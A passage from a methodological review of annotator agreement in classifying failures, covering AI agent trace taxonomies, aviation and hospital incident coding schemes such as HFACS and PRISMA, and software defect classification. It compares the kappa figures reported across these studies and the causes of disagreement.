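The two models were the same throughout, so their general ability cannot explain the range. But each environment has its own list of failure modes, and the lists share only three broad classes, for system, strategy and operation failures. Differences in either the traces or the categories could therefore explain the range.

Huang and colleagues attribute the low kappas for Jericho and BabyAI to more complex taxonomies. The number of categories does not support this, since ScienceWorld has the longest list and the second-highest kappa. Trace length fits the kappas somewhat better, because the two environments with the longest traces have the lowest kappas. But ScienceWorld is an exception here too, and six environments are too few to separate the effect of length from that of other differences between them.

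Two categories on the Jericho list overlap, which could cause disagreement in traces of any length. "Loop" covers an agent that repeats the same action in the same room without making progress. "Feedback blindness" covers an agent that repeats an action after learning that it failed. An agent that keeps pushing a locked door fits both. The annotators' instructions include a rule for telling perception error from decision error, but not for telling loop from feedback blindness.

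The kappa for Jericho probably leaves out many disagreements of this kind. It includes only failures for which the two models' step ranges overlap by at least half of their combined length. A "loop" label covers the whole loop, while "feedback blindness" covers just the first repeated step. If the loop is longer than two steps, the ranges overlap too little to count as the same failure, and the disagreement lowers the location score instead. The kappas may also be too high because both models revised the same draft, written by a rule-based program, and agreed automatically wherever neither changed the draft's label.

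The two trace sources in Qi and colleagues' study allow a cleaner comparison, because annotators from the same pool applied the same definitions to both. Agreement on all three questions was lower for programming traces, which averaged 120 steps, than for customer-service traces, which averaged 29. On the phase question, kappa was 0.73 for customer-service traces and 0.42 for programming traces. The categories were the same, so the traces must have contributed to the difference.

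The programming traces may have increased disagreement about phase by making the mistake harder to find, rather than harder to classify. Annotators who choose different steps are describing different mistakes, so they can give different phases without disagreeing about what any phase means. The share of pairs who chose different steps was 24.5 percentage points higher for the programming traces than for the customer-service traces, and the share who chose different phases was 22.2 points higher. The first increase could account for all of the second. Calculating agreement on phase only for pairs who chose the same step would test this.

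The reported kappa for the contradiction question fell much less, from 0.41 to 0.38, but the 0.38 is doubtful. With three categories, chance agreement is at least one third, so the reported raw agreement of 52.4% allows a kappa of at most 0.29. If the raw figure is correct, kappa fell by at least 0.12 rather than the reported 0.03.

The programming figures also leave out the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues dropped the 24 of their 110 programming traces on which no two annotators had chosen the same step. Including them would lower raw agreement on the step from 66.7% to about 52%. Dropping them makes sense for a benchmark that needs one answer per trace, but a team trying to find out why its annotators disagree would most need to reread those traces.

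## What incident coding in safety engineering adds

Aviation authorities, railways and hospitals have sorted accidents and near misses into categories for decades. Researchers in these fields have tested explanations for disagreement that agent studies have hardly examined, such as the professional background of the annotators (called coders or raters in these fields) and the length of the reports. Agreement has ranged from poor to almost perfect, even between teams that started from the same classification.

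### How a coder works through HFACS

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the best-known scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), for aviation accidents. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* traces it to psychologist James Reason's model, in which a front-line error leads to an accident because of weaknesses further back in the organization. HFACS has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organizational influences.

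A coder starts with what someone at the front line did and works up to the conditions behind it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2023) has investigators first piece together the sequence of events, then identify every abnormal event and the layers of conditions that allowed it.

In an invented incident, an air traffic controller lets an inspection vehicle onto a runway and ten minutes later clears a plane to land there. The pilot sees the vehicle and pulls up. According to the report, the controller was covering two positions because a colleague was ill, the supervisor had combined the positions despite heavy traffic, and two jobs at the unit had been vacant for a year.

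| Level | Evidence in the report | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The controller cleared a plane onto an occupied runway | Skill-based error |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | One person was covering two positions | Adverse mental state |
| Unsafe supervision | The supervisor combined the positions in heavy traffic | Planned inappropriate operations |
| Organizational influences | Two posts stayed vacant for a year | Resource management |

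The levels work like facets in that the coder can record a category at each one. The coder can therefore record both the controller's error and the staff shortage, instead of having to choose between them, as with the three labels for the failed room booking.

Choosing a category within a level is harder. A skill-based error is a failure to carry out a sound plan, for instance because the controller forgot the vehicle. If the controller had wrongly assumed that the vehicle had left, the category would be "decision error". If the controller had checked the runway and overlooked the vehicle, it would be "perceptual error". The report would read the same in all three cases. "Adverse mental state" is also a guess, because the report describes the workload but not its effect on the controller.

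### How well coders agree on HFACS categories

Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested the HFACS scheme with four air traffic controllers and three human factors specialists. The participants trained themselves with a workbook, then coded the findings of 14 incident reports from military air traffic control. The controllers agreed on 36.1% of the categories and the specialists on 34.5%. Agreement on the scheme's four levels was higher, at 64.8% for the controllers and 56.4% for the specialists.

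Chance explains part of the gap, because there are only four levels to choose from. If the controllers had used every option equally often, their figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.53 for levels and 0.33 for categories, so agreement would still have been considerably lower for the finer categories.

Air traffic controllers agreed with one another about as little as human factors specialists did. But seven coders are too few to reveal a modest difference, and agreement within each group doesn't show whether the two groups tend to choose different categories. When two aviation researchers, Wen-Chin Li and Don Harris, had an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist code 523 Taiwanese air force accidents, the kappas for individual categories ranged from 0.44 to 0.83, so people from different professions can evidently agree quite well on some categories. *A qualitative, multi-framework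 methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* warns that researchers' backgrounds may shape how they read an incident. That is plausible, but these tests don't show that background is a main cause of low agreement.

In an earlier test of the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS, Olsen and Shorrock also had controllers recode reports they had coded before. Eleven controllers who coded the same two reports agreed with one another on 39.9% of categories. Four controllers who recoded five reports after 4 to 20 months repeated only 36% to 46% of their own choices. If the controllers had held different but settled views of the categories, they should have agreed with themselves much more than with one another. Vague category boundaries or reports with too little detail would explain the result better, although some controllers may also have forgotten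 their training after so long.

The developers of HFACS are more optimistic about its reliability. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, with higher figures where coders had more training. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that eight of the 14 had not set out to examine reliability and that five of the other six had found the scheme unreliable. Burnham said the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in 2015 for this reason.

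Much of the dispute concerns the US military's version, which adds 147 detailed subcategories called nanocodes. In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell argued that nanocodes are not part of HFACS. He also blamed poor training, small numbers of cases, and tests in which coders had to find the causes before classifying them. But Olsen's coders used the original 19 categories and classified findings Olsen had already identified. Shappell's other two explanations could still apply, because the coders were self-taught and the number of reports was small.

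In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues asked 125 safety professionals who had just attended a two-day workshop to classify 95 statements from accident reports, five for each category. Shappell, who took part in the study, describes their agreement as acceptable. One statement was that a captain chose to go on fishing despite forecasts of severe weather, and the word "chose" makes it fairly obvious that this was a decision. Ten graduate students had tried the statements beforehand, and Ergai had rewritten those that gave them trouble. The study therefore shows that trained people can agree when someone else has isolated the cause and described it clearly, which is easier than coding a whole incident.

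### Which figures show agreement on codes

*Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* (Ross, Wallace and Davies, 2004) defines reliability as users' consensus on which codes apply to an event. The paper discusses problems with correlations, indices of concordance, and coefficients that correct for chance.

A correlation can be high when coders use each category about equally often, even if they apply it to different events. Ross and Plunkett (2004), in *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management*, cite a case in which two patterns of root-cause codes had a correlation of 0.837, although the coders agreed on only 42% of individual cases. The discrepancy can be larger still. Suppose two coders each put 40 incidents in category A, 30 in B, 20 in C and 10 in D. Their totals have a correlation of 1, yet they may not have given a single incident the same code:

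| First coder's category | Second coder's categories for the same incidents |
|---|---|
| A (40 incidents) | 30 in B, 10 in C |
| B (30 incidents) | 10 in A, 10 in C, 10 in D |
| C (20 incidents) | 20 in A |
| D (10 incidents) | 10 in A |

Matching totals may be enough for a manager who only wants to know which category is largest. But Ross and Plunkett also describe a railway reporting system in which a warning went off when staff mentioned fatigue unusually often in a week. Someone then has to examine the incidents behind the warning, and these two coders would give that person different incidents. Developers face the same problem when they use failure counts to choose a repair and then read the traces to design it.

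An index of concordance divides the number of matching codes by the total number of matching and non-matching codes. As with MAST's 14 modes, the result depends on whether a code that neither coder used counts as a match. Suppose two coders each choose five of the 147 nanocodes and have one in common, so they differ on eight. Counting every nanocode gives 139 matches out of 147, or 95%. Counting only the codes that at least one of them used gives one out of nine, or 11%. Burnham raised this problem with the three studies of the US military version that the HFACS review had listed as reliable. Their overall figures were good because the coders agreed that most nanocodes clearly didn't apply.

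Wallace and Ross, in *Taxonomic output validity*, also distrust the usual chance-corrected coefficients and prefer conditional probabilities. In the nanocode example, if one coder has used a code, the probability that the other has used it too is one in five. This is easier to understand than a coefficient and hard to misread. However, kappa would also be low here, at 0.17, so the misleading figure is the 95% raw agreement.

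### Finding the causes before naming them

Dutch hospital researchers using a method called PRISMA have measured agreement on finding causes separately from agreement on naming them. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* (Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. The analyst writes the event at the top of a page and its direct causes below it, then keeps asking why each cause occurred. This produces a tree with the root causes at the bottom. The analyst then gives each root cause one of 20 codes in five main groups: technical, organisational, human, patient-related and other.

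Two analysts agreed only moderately on how many root causes an event had, with a kappa of 0.45. Kappa for classifying root causes was 0.70 on the main groups and 0.63 on the 20 codes.

The number of causes depends on when the analyst stops asking why. In one of Smits and colleagues' examples, a laboratory worker kept blood samples until the testing machine was full. An analyst studying delays in the emergency department might stop there. Another might ask why the laboratory worked that way and find a second cause in the laboratory's budget. Smits and colleagues stopped when they ran out of objective information, and left out the reporters' presumptions. Half of their 522 events had one root cause and 39% had two, so asking why once more could often double the count.

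PRISMA's small drop from 0.70 to 0.63 also shows that finer categories don't always reduce agreement much. The drop was larger in *Getting the whole story*, a study of patient complaints and staff reports, where AC1 for patients' reports was 0.69 on broad domains and 0.55 on specific problems. PRISMA's drop may be smaller partly because its codebook defines each of its 20 codes, often with an example.

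### Thin reports and missing categories

The World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety sorts incidents by type, such as falls or medication. Mikkelsen, Thommesen and Andersen (2013), in *Validating the Danish adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification*, tested a version with 29 types. They sent 58 real incident reports to hospital safety managers, 33 of whom replied. The managers had a short user guide and two worked examples, and could choose as many types as applied.

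The mean kappa per report was 0.513. Each manager chose 2.5 types per report on average, but together they chose 8.9 different ones. Managers with more experience with the previous Danish classification agreed no better than the rest.

Agreement rose by 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words in a report. One report stated only that nobody had ordered a chest X-ray that should have been done, and that the patient stayed in hospital longer as a result. The managers chose 11 types for it, including communication, waiting times, appointments and handovers. Mikkelsen and colleagues thought the text supported four of them. They suspect the managers guessed at what the report left out, although the instructions told them not to speculate.

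Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the two reports with the lowest agreement describe their incidents quite clearly. In one, a psychiatric patient walked out of a closed ward with a maintenance worker. In the other, a refuse collector propped the door open and a patient escaped. The Danish list has no type for a patient who escapes, and managers spread their choices over restraint, buildings, resources, "other" and several more. A similarly brief report of a power cut had one of the highest kappas, 0.80, because it fitted "buildings and infrastructure".

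Mikkelsen and colleagues consider the classification exhaustive, partly because few managers used the "other" types. The escapes are evidence against this, because most managers chose a type that nearly fitted rather than an "other" type.

Kappa by type ranged from almost zero to 1. It was 0.94 for falls and 0.83 for medication, but 0.31 for "resources and organization" and 0.27 for "communication and documentation", two of the most common types. The study reports that common types strongly tended to have low agreement. This is partly because it counted a type as present in a report if even one manager chose it, which makes confusing types look more common. About 28 managers coded each report, so if each had a 5% chance of choosing a type that didn't apply, at least one would choose it in 76% of reports.

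"Resources and organization" was probably also too broad, since understaffing or poor planning may play a part in almost any incident. At least one manager chose it for 56 of the 58 reports. The Danish team later divided it and the communication type into subtypes. That should make the labels more informative, but coders might disagree about the subtypes instead.

### Guessing what someone was thinking

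Several teams do not let coders infer anything. For *Patient safety in prisons*, coders recorded only what the reports stated explicitly. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean accidents, bases each category on findings that an investigator would write down. For instance, coders record a maintenance deficiency if the track measurements exceeded the permitted limit and the investigators named this as a cause.

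Under these rules, coders judge what is written in a document instead of what someone was thinking, but they are limited to what the investigators chose to look for. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) examined 300 investigations of serious incidents in Australian health services. They found that 47% of the contributing factors concerned people, such as staff communication or the patient's condition, and that 23% of the investigations named no contributing factor. Coders who follow such reports exactly could agree perfectly and still miss most of what was wrong with the organisation.

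A surgical study suggests that categories about thinking are not always the hardest to apply. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, Ey, Kollias and colleagues (2024) sorted errors behind surgical deaths into four categories. Two reviewers with the same training coded 412 cases. The reviewers then added 50 example errors to the codebook, and two reviewers coded about 430 new cases.

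| Category | Kappa before the examples | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and teamwork | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Decision-making | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Situational awareness | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Leadership | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Situational awareness (whether the surgeon grasped what was going on) had the highest kappa in the first round and the lowest in the second. The examples may have made this category harder to apply, but the study can't establish that because the cases and one of the two reviewers also changed between rounds. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the examples improved agreement in the other three categories.

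Ey and colleagues also introduced a rule for errors that lead to other errors. In their example, a junior doctor mistakes a flesh-destroying infection for a milder one and so doesn't call the consultant urgently. Ey and colleagues class the misjudgement as the primary error and the failure to call as a resultant one, because communication training would not have prevented it.

### Whether redesigning a scheme raised agreement

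Olsen then studied coding schemes in general at UNSW, an Australian university, with Ann Williamson as doctoral supervisor. They drew questions from classification theory, compared published reliability studies statistically, and made four recommendations for developing and using such schemes. According to UNSW, the recommendations improved reliability by more than 20% at every level of a classification system.

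That is good evidence that low agreement can be improved, but how much is unclear. Starting from 36%, the controllers' agreement in 2011, a relative gain of 20% would give 43%, while a gain of 20 percentage points would give 56%. The recommendations covered how to use a scheme as well as how to design it, so the gain can't be attributed to better categories alone.

Agreement also improved in research on accidents in outdoor education. In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, 14 risk managers coded ten incidents with a prototype taxonomy that had three levels of detail, and they had trouble with the second and third levels. Taylor, Goode and colleagues (2015) tested a revised version in *Which code is it?* and found much better agreement. But they used 13 human factors experts and only three incidents, so the coders and the cases had changed along with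 the categories. The experts still confused some codes and inferred things that the reports didn't state.

*Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) tested another scheme for the same sector, with 14 broad codes and 107 specific ones. Coders were acceptably consistent with themselves over time but not with one another, whereas Olsen and Shorrock's controllers showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that each coder had a settled reading of the codes but that these readings differed, which calls for clearer definitions or joint training more than for better reports.

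### Why some teams agree so well

Bowditch and colleagues sorted their 300 investigations by incident type using the same WHO classification as the Danish test. Their kappa was 0.95 for incident type and 0.82 for the more detailed question of what had gone wrong. The two studies differed in almost every way that might affect agreement.

| | Mikkelsen and colleagues | Bowditch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
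| Coders | 33 | 2 |
| Preparation | Short guide, two worked examples | 20 investigations classified together |
| Average length of text | 113 words | 21.5 pages |
| Labels | Every type that applied | One primary type |
| Items in the test | 58 | 40 |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0.95 |

Two other studies scored pairs of coders only on the main type, and both pairs reached a kappa of 0.73. For *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems*, two researchers discussed 300 reports until they agreed, then coded a further sample independently. For *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, two coders first held several meetings with experts in the classification. Joint preparation and a single label therefore seem to account for much of the difference. The long investigations may explain some of the rest, because their writers had already worked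 out what happened.

Like MAST's annotators, the two Australian coders may have settled on unwritten conventions while classifying the first 20 investigations together. The Danish test came closer to measuring whether strangers using the same guide would agree.

The high agreement figures also cover what happened, not why. When Bowditch and colleagues moved on to contributing factors, one researcher coded each report. The team met weekly to settle unclear cases, such as how to tell an organisation's policy from a local practice, and wrote each decision into a new version of the codebook. That is sensible practice, but without independent coding there is no kappa for the harder question of why incidents happened.

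### What carries over to agent traces

Flight-deck transcripts are the closest match in this research to agent traces. In *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, three coders worked through 110 new transcripts (about 100,000 words) to record how crews voiced safety concerns and responded to them. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77 overall and 0.96 on whether someone had raised a concern. The coders had helped to refine the scheme and met about every two weeks, so newcomers might agree less. Still, the result suggests that people can agree on long records when the categories describe what someone said or did.

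The advice to write longer reports does not apply to agent traces. At the Danish rate of improvement, agreement would be perfect at about 500 words, so the trend must level off early. Most agent traces are already far longer than that, and Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed less on the longer ones. Annotators of agent traces more often have trouble finding the relevant passage, or lack one particular fact, such as why a tool rejected a call.

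PRISMA's rule about presumptions does carry over to the agent's own explanations. If a model writes that it is retrying because the service is probably busy, the trace proves that it wrote this, but not that the service was busy or that this was why it retried. An annotator can record the stated reason as evidence without treating it as the cause. HFACS's distinction between forgetting and deciding is harder to transfer because it depends on intent. For the booking agent, "repeated an identical call after an error message" is a safer category than "forgot the error" or "decided to ignore it".

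The upper levels of HFACS cover causes that agent taxonomies often leave out. For example, a developer may have written a booking tool that returns only "Request failed", or a team may have released the agent without a retry limit. These decisions correspond roughly to the supervision and organisation levels, but they were made before the run began and don't appear in its trace. Annotators who see only the trace will tend to blame the agent or the tool, so a team that wants to code such causes must also give them the agent's instructions, its settings and the tool's history.

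Smits and colleagues interviewed the person who had reported each event to learn what the written account left out. Asking a model afterwards why it acted is a poor substitute, because it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the action. But developers, unlike accident investigators, can run the agent again from the same point with one thing changed. If the booking agent stops repeating itself when the tool returns "Two rooms match; please specify one", the uninformative message contributed to the loop. If the agent still repeats itself, the message was probably not the main problem. Models don't always respond the same way, so the team would need to run both versions several times before changing the label.

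## What software defect classification adds

Software teams have classified defects for decades. They have one advantage over accident investigators, because someone usually fixes each defect and whoever classifies it can then look at what changed. Software researchers also distinguish the cause of a failure from its visible effects, while many agent taxonomies list the two together.

### Fault, error and failure

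*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people often use interchangeably. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state, such as a wrong stored value, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Many errors cause no failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

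Whether an event is a fault, an error or a failure depends on where the system's boundary lies. Suppose the service in the failed room booking rejected the call because its database password had expired. The expired password is the fault, the lost database connection is the error, and the rejected call is the booking service's failure. For the agent, the rejected call is an external fault. The agent keeps treating the call as worth repeating, which is an error in its own state. Its failure is that the user ends up without a room.

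A taxonomy that lists "external tool fault", "wrong assumption" and "task not completed" side by side mixes different stages of the same causal chain. Annotators will disagree unless the codebook specifies which stage to label.

The codebook also has to define "fault" and "error". *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* treats a fault as the manifestation of an error, whereas Avižienis and colleagues treat an error as the result of a fault. Annotators trained in different traditions could therefore swap the labels even when they agree about what happened.

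Even with clear definitions, someone has to judge how far back to look for a fault. Avižienis and colleagues note that investigators often trace a failure to several faults. They add that failures can be "subjective and disputable", since a system may meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, gave each of 385 faults in open-source agent software separate labels for fault type, visible symptom and root cause. The separate labels allowed them to calculate which symptoms tend to accompany which causes. For example, requests that fail at login often go with code that handles expired credentials badly. Their two annotators met after every 25 items to settle unclear cases, so the finished labels don't show how often two people working alone would agree.

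### Orthogonal Defect Classification

IBM developed the best-known defect scheme so that teams could learn from defects during a project. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) compare classifying a defect to locating a point by its coordinates, with a separate value on each axis, or facet. The defect type describes the correction, and the trigger describes the condition that exposed the defect. Other facets include severity and the effect on customers.

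Each facet has few categories, because people find it easier to choose correctly from a short list. There are eight defect types:

| Defect type | What the correction involves |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability or interface, requiring a formal design change |
| Algorithm | How a task is carried out, without a design change |
| Interface | Communication with other components |
| Checking | Validation of data before the program uses it |
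| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as a variable's starting value |
| Timing/serialization | Management of shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Version control and assembly of the product |
| Documentation | Publications and maintenance notes |

The programmer who corrects a defect usually chooses its type, based on what they corrected. A separate table then links each type to the stage of development at which the defect was introduced. A function defect, for instance, points to high-level design, even if a tester finds it at the very end. Some schemes asked programmers to name the stage themselves. Chillarege and colleagues considered the answers an opinion survey, because programmers know what they have just corrected but would have to guess about the process as a whole.

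In one pilot, function defects grew to almost half of all defects by the last period of testing. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that the team should have reviewed the design again instead of testing more intensively. The researchers had picked this project because they already knew it had gone badly, so the pilot shows that defect types can explain a known problem, which is easier than predicting one.

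They also let a team merge two types that point to the same stage if nobody needs the finer distinction. The merging test alone cannot establish whether anyone needs it.

Agent researchers can't copy the defect type directly, because annotators usually label a trace before anyone has corrected the agent. The correction also depends on who makes it. If a program crashes because a variable is empty, one programmer might give it a starting value (assignment) and another might test for the empty case (checking). Similarly, the correction for the booking agent could be a retry limit or a more informative error message. Annotators who see the correction can agree on its type, but their agreement partly reflects which correction the programmer chose.

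### A confused pair of defect types

Chillarege and colleagues argued that distinct defect types would reduce mistakes. In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (1998), El Emam and Wieczorek knew of no systematic test of this claim and ran one on 605 defects from code inspections at a German company. In each inspection, two people, one of whom had written the code, searched it separately with a checklist and classified what they found. They then met to discard false alarms and agree on a type for each defect. Three people took part overall, in two different pairs.

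Agreement could be calculated only for defects that both inspectors in a pair had found independently. There were 99 of these for the first pair and 41 for the second, less than a quarter of the total. Kappa was 0.66 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second.

The project used 11 defect types adapted from IBM's list. The first pair tended to confuse two of them, "assignment" and "data", and developers told El Emam and Wieczorek that they sometimes had trouble telling these apart. This may be because a missing variable could easily fit both types on the checklist. Under "assignment", inspectors asked whether the program defined all the library variables that describe an object's state, and under "data", they asked whether any variables were missing from the object's definition.

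When El Emam and Wieczorek merged the "data" and "assignment" defect types, kappa rose to 0.73 for the first pair of raters and stayed at 0.82 for the second. Judging by how common the types were, the merger removed roughly five to eight of the first pair's 25 or so disagreements. They proposed either clarifying the difference between the two types or merging them. This is an early case of researchers using disagreement as evidence about the categories as well as the people applying them.

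Clarifying the categories seems better than merging them. The team had added "data" because it believed these defects needed different action, and a merger would hide that difference. The evidence for a faulty category is also fairly weak, since only one pair showed the confusion and the paper tests no other merger for comparison. But the inspectors' labels, the developers' remarks and the overlapping checklist all support that diagnosis, making it much more convincing than the rise in kappa alone would.

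The inspectors classified defects before the author corrected them, so they lacked the information that IBM's scheme relies on. But they knew the project and discussed the type of every defect at their meetings. They had probably learned a good deal about each other's habits by the later inspections.

### Students, examples and training

Falessi and Cantone (2006), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, tested the defect types on people with much less experience. They recruited 112 second-year students and trained them for six hours, with at least two worked examples of each type. The students then had up to three hours to classify the defects in 24 short pieces of code, each with one planted defect and comments showing the correction. They chose from six types, which excluded timing defects because the students had not yet studied the programming those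 involve.

All the students received the same training, but the planted defects differed in how closely they resembled the examples.

| Similar examples shown in training | Students choosing the most common answer | Chance that two students chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 60% |
| Two or more | 89% | 17% |

If the students used all six types equally often, these rates of disagreement would correspond to kappas of about 0.28 and 0.80. Falessi and Cantone conclude that training is necessary for agreement, and expect experienced professionals to agree almost completely.

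The second claim goes well beyond the data, and the first needs qualifying. All the students analysed had attended the six hours of training, so the experiment compares results on different defects rather than trained and untrained people. Students may have recognised a defect because it looked like one from the lectures, without understanding the type any better. They did poorly on unfamiliar defects despite the definitions, the lectures and a visible correction. Another hundred students, who had missed some of the training or the programming course, did the task separately. Their answers would have allowed a more direct comparison of the effect of training, but the paper leaves them out.

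Examples didn't always help the students agree. For five of the 12 defects that resembled at least one example, pairs of students still disagreed at least 40% of the time. The students also rarely recognised when they were in doubt. They could leave a defect unclassified or give it two types, but 97% of their answers were a single type. A "cannot tell" option is therefore a poor way to detect confusion among beginners, who may not notice that a second category fits.

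Students tended to confuse particular pairs of defect types. Where "checking" was the most common answer, 83% of students chose it and about 12% chose "algorithm", leaving 5% for everything else. Students also confused "algorithm" with "assignment", and "relationship" (a type IBM had added since 1992) with "interface". Falessi and Cantone recommend clearer definitions and more training on these pairs.

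Falessi and Cantone compare their results with a 2004 study by Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin, in which eight people with at least a master's degree but little experience of classifying defects independently sorted 30 faults. Henningsson and Wohlin concluded that the material they had supplied was not good enough to produce agreement. According to Falessi and Cantone, the 2004 participants also confused "algorithm" with "assignment" and with "checking", despite having more education. When different people confuse the same types on different faults, the definitions are a more likely cause than anything specific to one group.

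### Training or better categories?

The inspectors agreed better than most of the other groups, but no one can say how much of that was due to training, because they also had experience, knew the code, met regularly and used a different list of types. Even with these advantages, the first pair confused "assignment" with "data". More meetings would probably not have helped while the checklist had nearly the same question under both.

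The students' results suggest the opposite problem. Their definitions may have been adequate in principle but too abstract to apply without examples. MAST's model annotator also did much better once it had examples. An example from a lecture can also go into the codebook, where future annotators will see it, so the same example can both train people and improve the scheme. When annotators confuse two categories, a sensible first step is to write down several cases near the boundary, with the reason for each decision. If new annotators still confuse the two on cases unlike the examples, the categories themselves need changing.

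Some disagreement comes from what annotators don't know about the software. *Two datasets of defect reports labeled by a crowd of annotators* (Hernández-González, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a project in which the researchers had no domain expert, so they used five annotators of unknown reliability. The annotators labeled reports by IBM's "impact" facet, which covers effects on the customer such as lost performance or difficult installation. Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026) calculates kappa for these annotators, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.26 to 0.29 for 962 reports and 0.28 to 0.33 for another 675.

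Shape of Code suggests that outsiders could not judge effects such as migration problems from the text of a report alone. If so, the annotators would need the product's history or someone who uses it, and neither training in the definitions nor new categories would help much. The categories may also overlap, since the list includes both "bug" and "reliability". Asking people who know the products to label the same reports would show which explanation matters more.

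At the other extreme, two raters in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorted 30 cases in which model judges had wrongly passed or failed an agent's run. They agreed on which of seven root causes applied in 29 cases, for a kappa of 0.957. The paper attributes this agreement to categories that describe concrete, observable behaviour. That is plausible, but the raters also had unusually good evidence, since they were given the correct outcome and the judges' written reasoning. To separate the two explanations, raters would have to label similar cases using the same evidence but vaguer categories.

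### Four questions about each agent failure

Li and colleagues bring the use of facets to agents in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. Besides the 1,196 failures from GitHub, where developers discuss and repair software, they collected 397 from research papers. For each failure, annotators answer four questions:

- Was the agent responsible, something outside it, or both?
- Which of 65 types of failure was it?
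- At which of five stages did it arise: the underlying model and its training, interpreting the goal, planning, execution or the final answer?
- Which of six capabilities was involved: perception, learning, reasoning, carrying out actions, self-regulation or interaction?

A tool call can fail because the agent invented an argument or because the service was down. The stage (execution) and the capability (carrying out actions) are the same in both cases, so annotators who disagree about responsibility can still record the same stage and capability.

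The codebook also has boundary rules for each decision:

| Decision | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Where the failure began | Choose the stage where the evidence shows the defect entered, or otherwise where it first became visible | A misunderstood goal that leads to a wrong answer belongs to goal interpretation |
| Planning or execution | Separate choices in the plan from actions at run time | A badly chosen tool is planning; malformed arguments to the right tool are execution |
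| Capability | Separate decisions from actions, and memory from monitoring | A malformed command is action; repeating a failed attempt is self-regulation |
| Responsibility | Use "Mixed" only if both sides contributed materially or the evidence can't settle it | A malformed tool reply that the agent failed to check is Mixed |
| Level of detail | Choose the most specific type the evidence supports | Use a general code if only responsibility is clear |

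Under the first rule, annotators must judge where a defect entered, which Chillarege and colleagues tried to avoid. The rule limits guessing by requiring evidence and providing a fallback. For the booking run, annotators would have to decide whether the trouble began when the agent guessed between two rooms or when the service rejected the call. The trace does not show whether the guess caused the rejection, so they would have to use the first visible sign of trouble, and they could still disagree about what that was.

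In a pilot, agreement between annotators (kappa) was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Li and colleagues attributed this to unclear boundaries and inconsistent readings of the finer categories, and revised the codebook, the rules and the templates for extracting evidence. A second person then labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from research papers without seeing earlier labels or a model's suggestions.

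| Question | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The four GitHub figures are too close together to rank, since each has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. They are good evidence that someone other than the original annotator can apply the categories, and they come from a far larger sample than MAST's rounds. They don't show how much the revision helped, because the second annotator first practised on other failures and nobody labelled the 150 failures with the old codebook. The task was also easier than reading a whole trace, because a model had already split the material into single failures and people had checked the splits.

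Li and colleagues divide the 65 types into agentic, non-agentic and mixed branches, so annotators who disagree about responsibility must also choose different types. If the 150 failures were typical of the full GitHub set, the two people disagreed about responsibility on about 22 of them and about type on about 46. Nearly half of the disagreements over type would then follow from disagreements over responsibility. If a type such as "failed tool call" were available whoever was responsible, annotators could agree on what happened even when they disagreed about why.

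The longer list does cover failures that MAST omits. Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 modes and found that 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. Much of this difference comes from what each team studied. MAST is based on conversations between agents and divides failures in them more finely than the longer list does, while GitHub issues often concern tools and infrastructure.

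The exact percentage is uncertain, because people can also disagree about whether a failure fits a taxonomy. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures individually and compared the results with those they got by matching types. The two methods agreed on 36 failures, a kappa of only about 0.32. Both methods still found that most of the 50 did not fit.

### Why a model agreed more than a second person

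Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.1 label all the failures. For the type of GitHub failure, the model's kappa with the main human annotator was 0.81, compared with 0.65 between the two human annotators. The higher kappa does not by itself show that the model applies the codebook more reliably than a person does.

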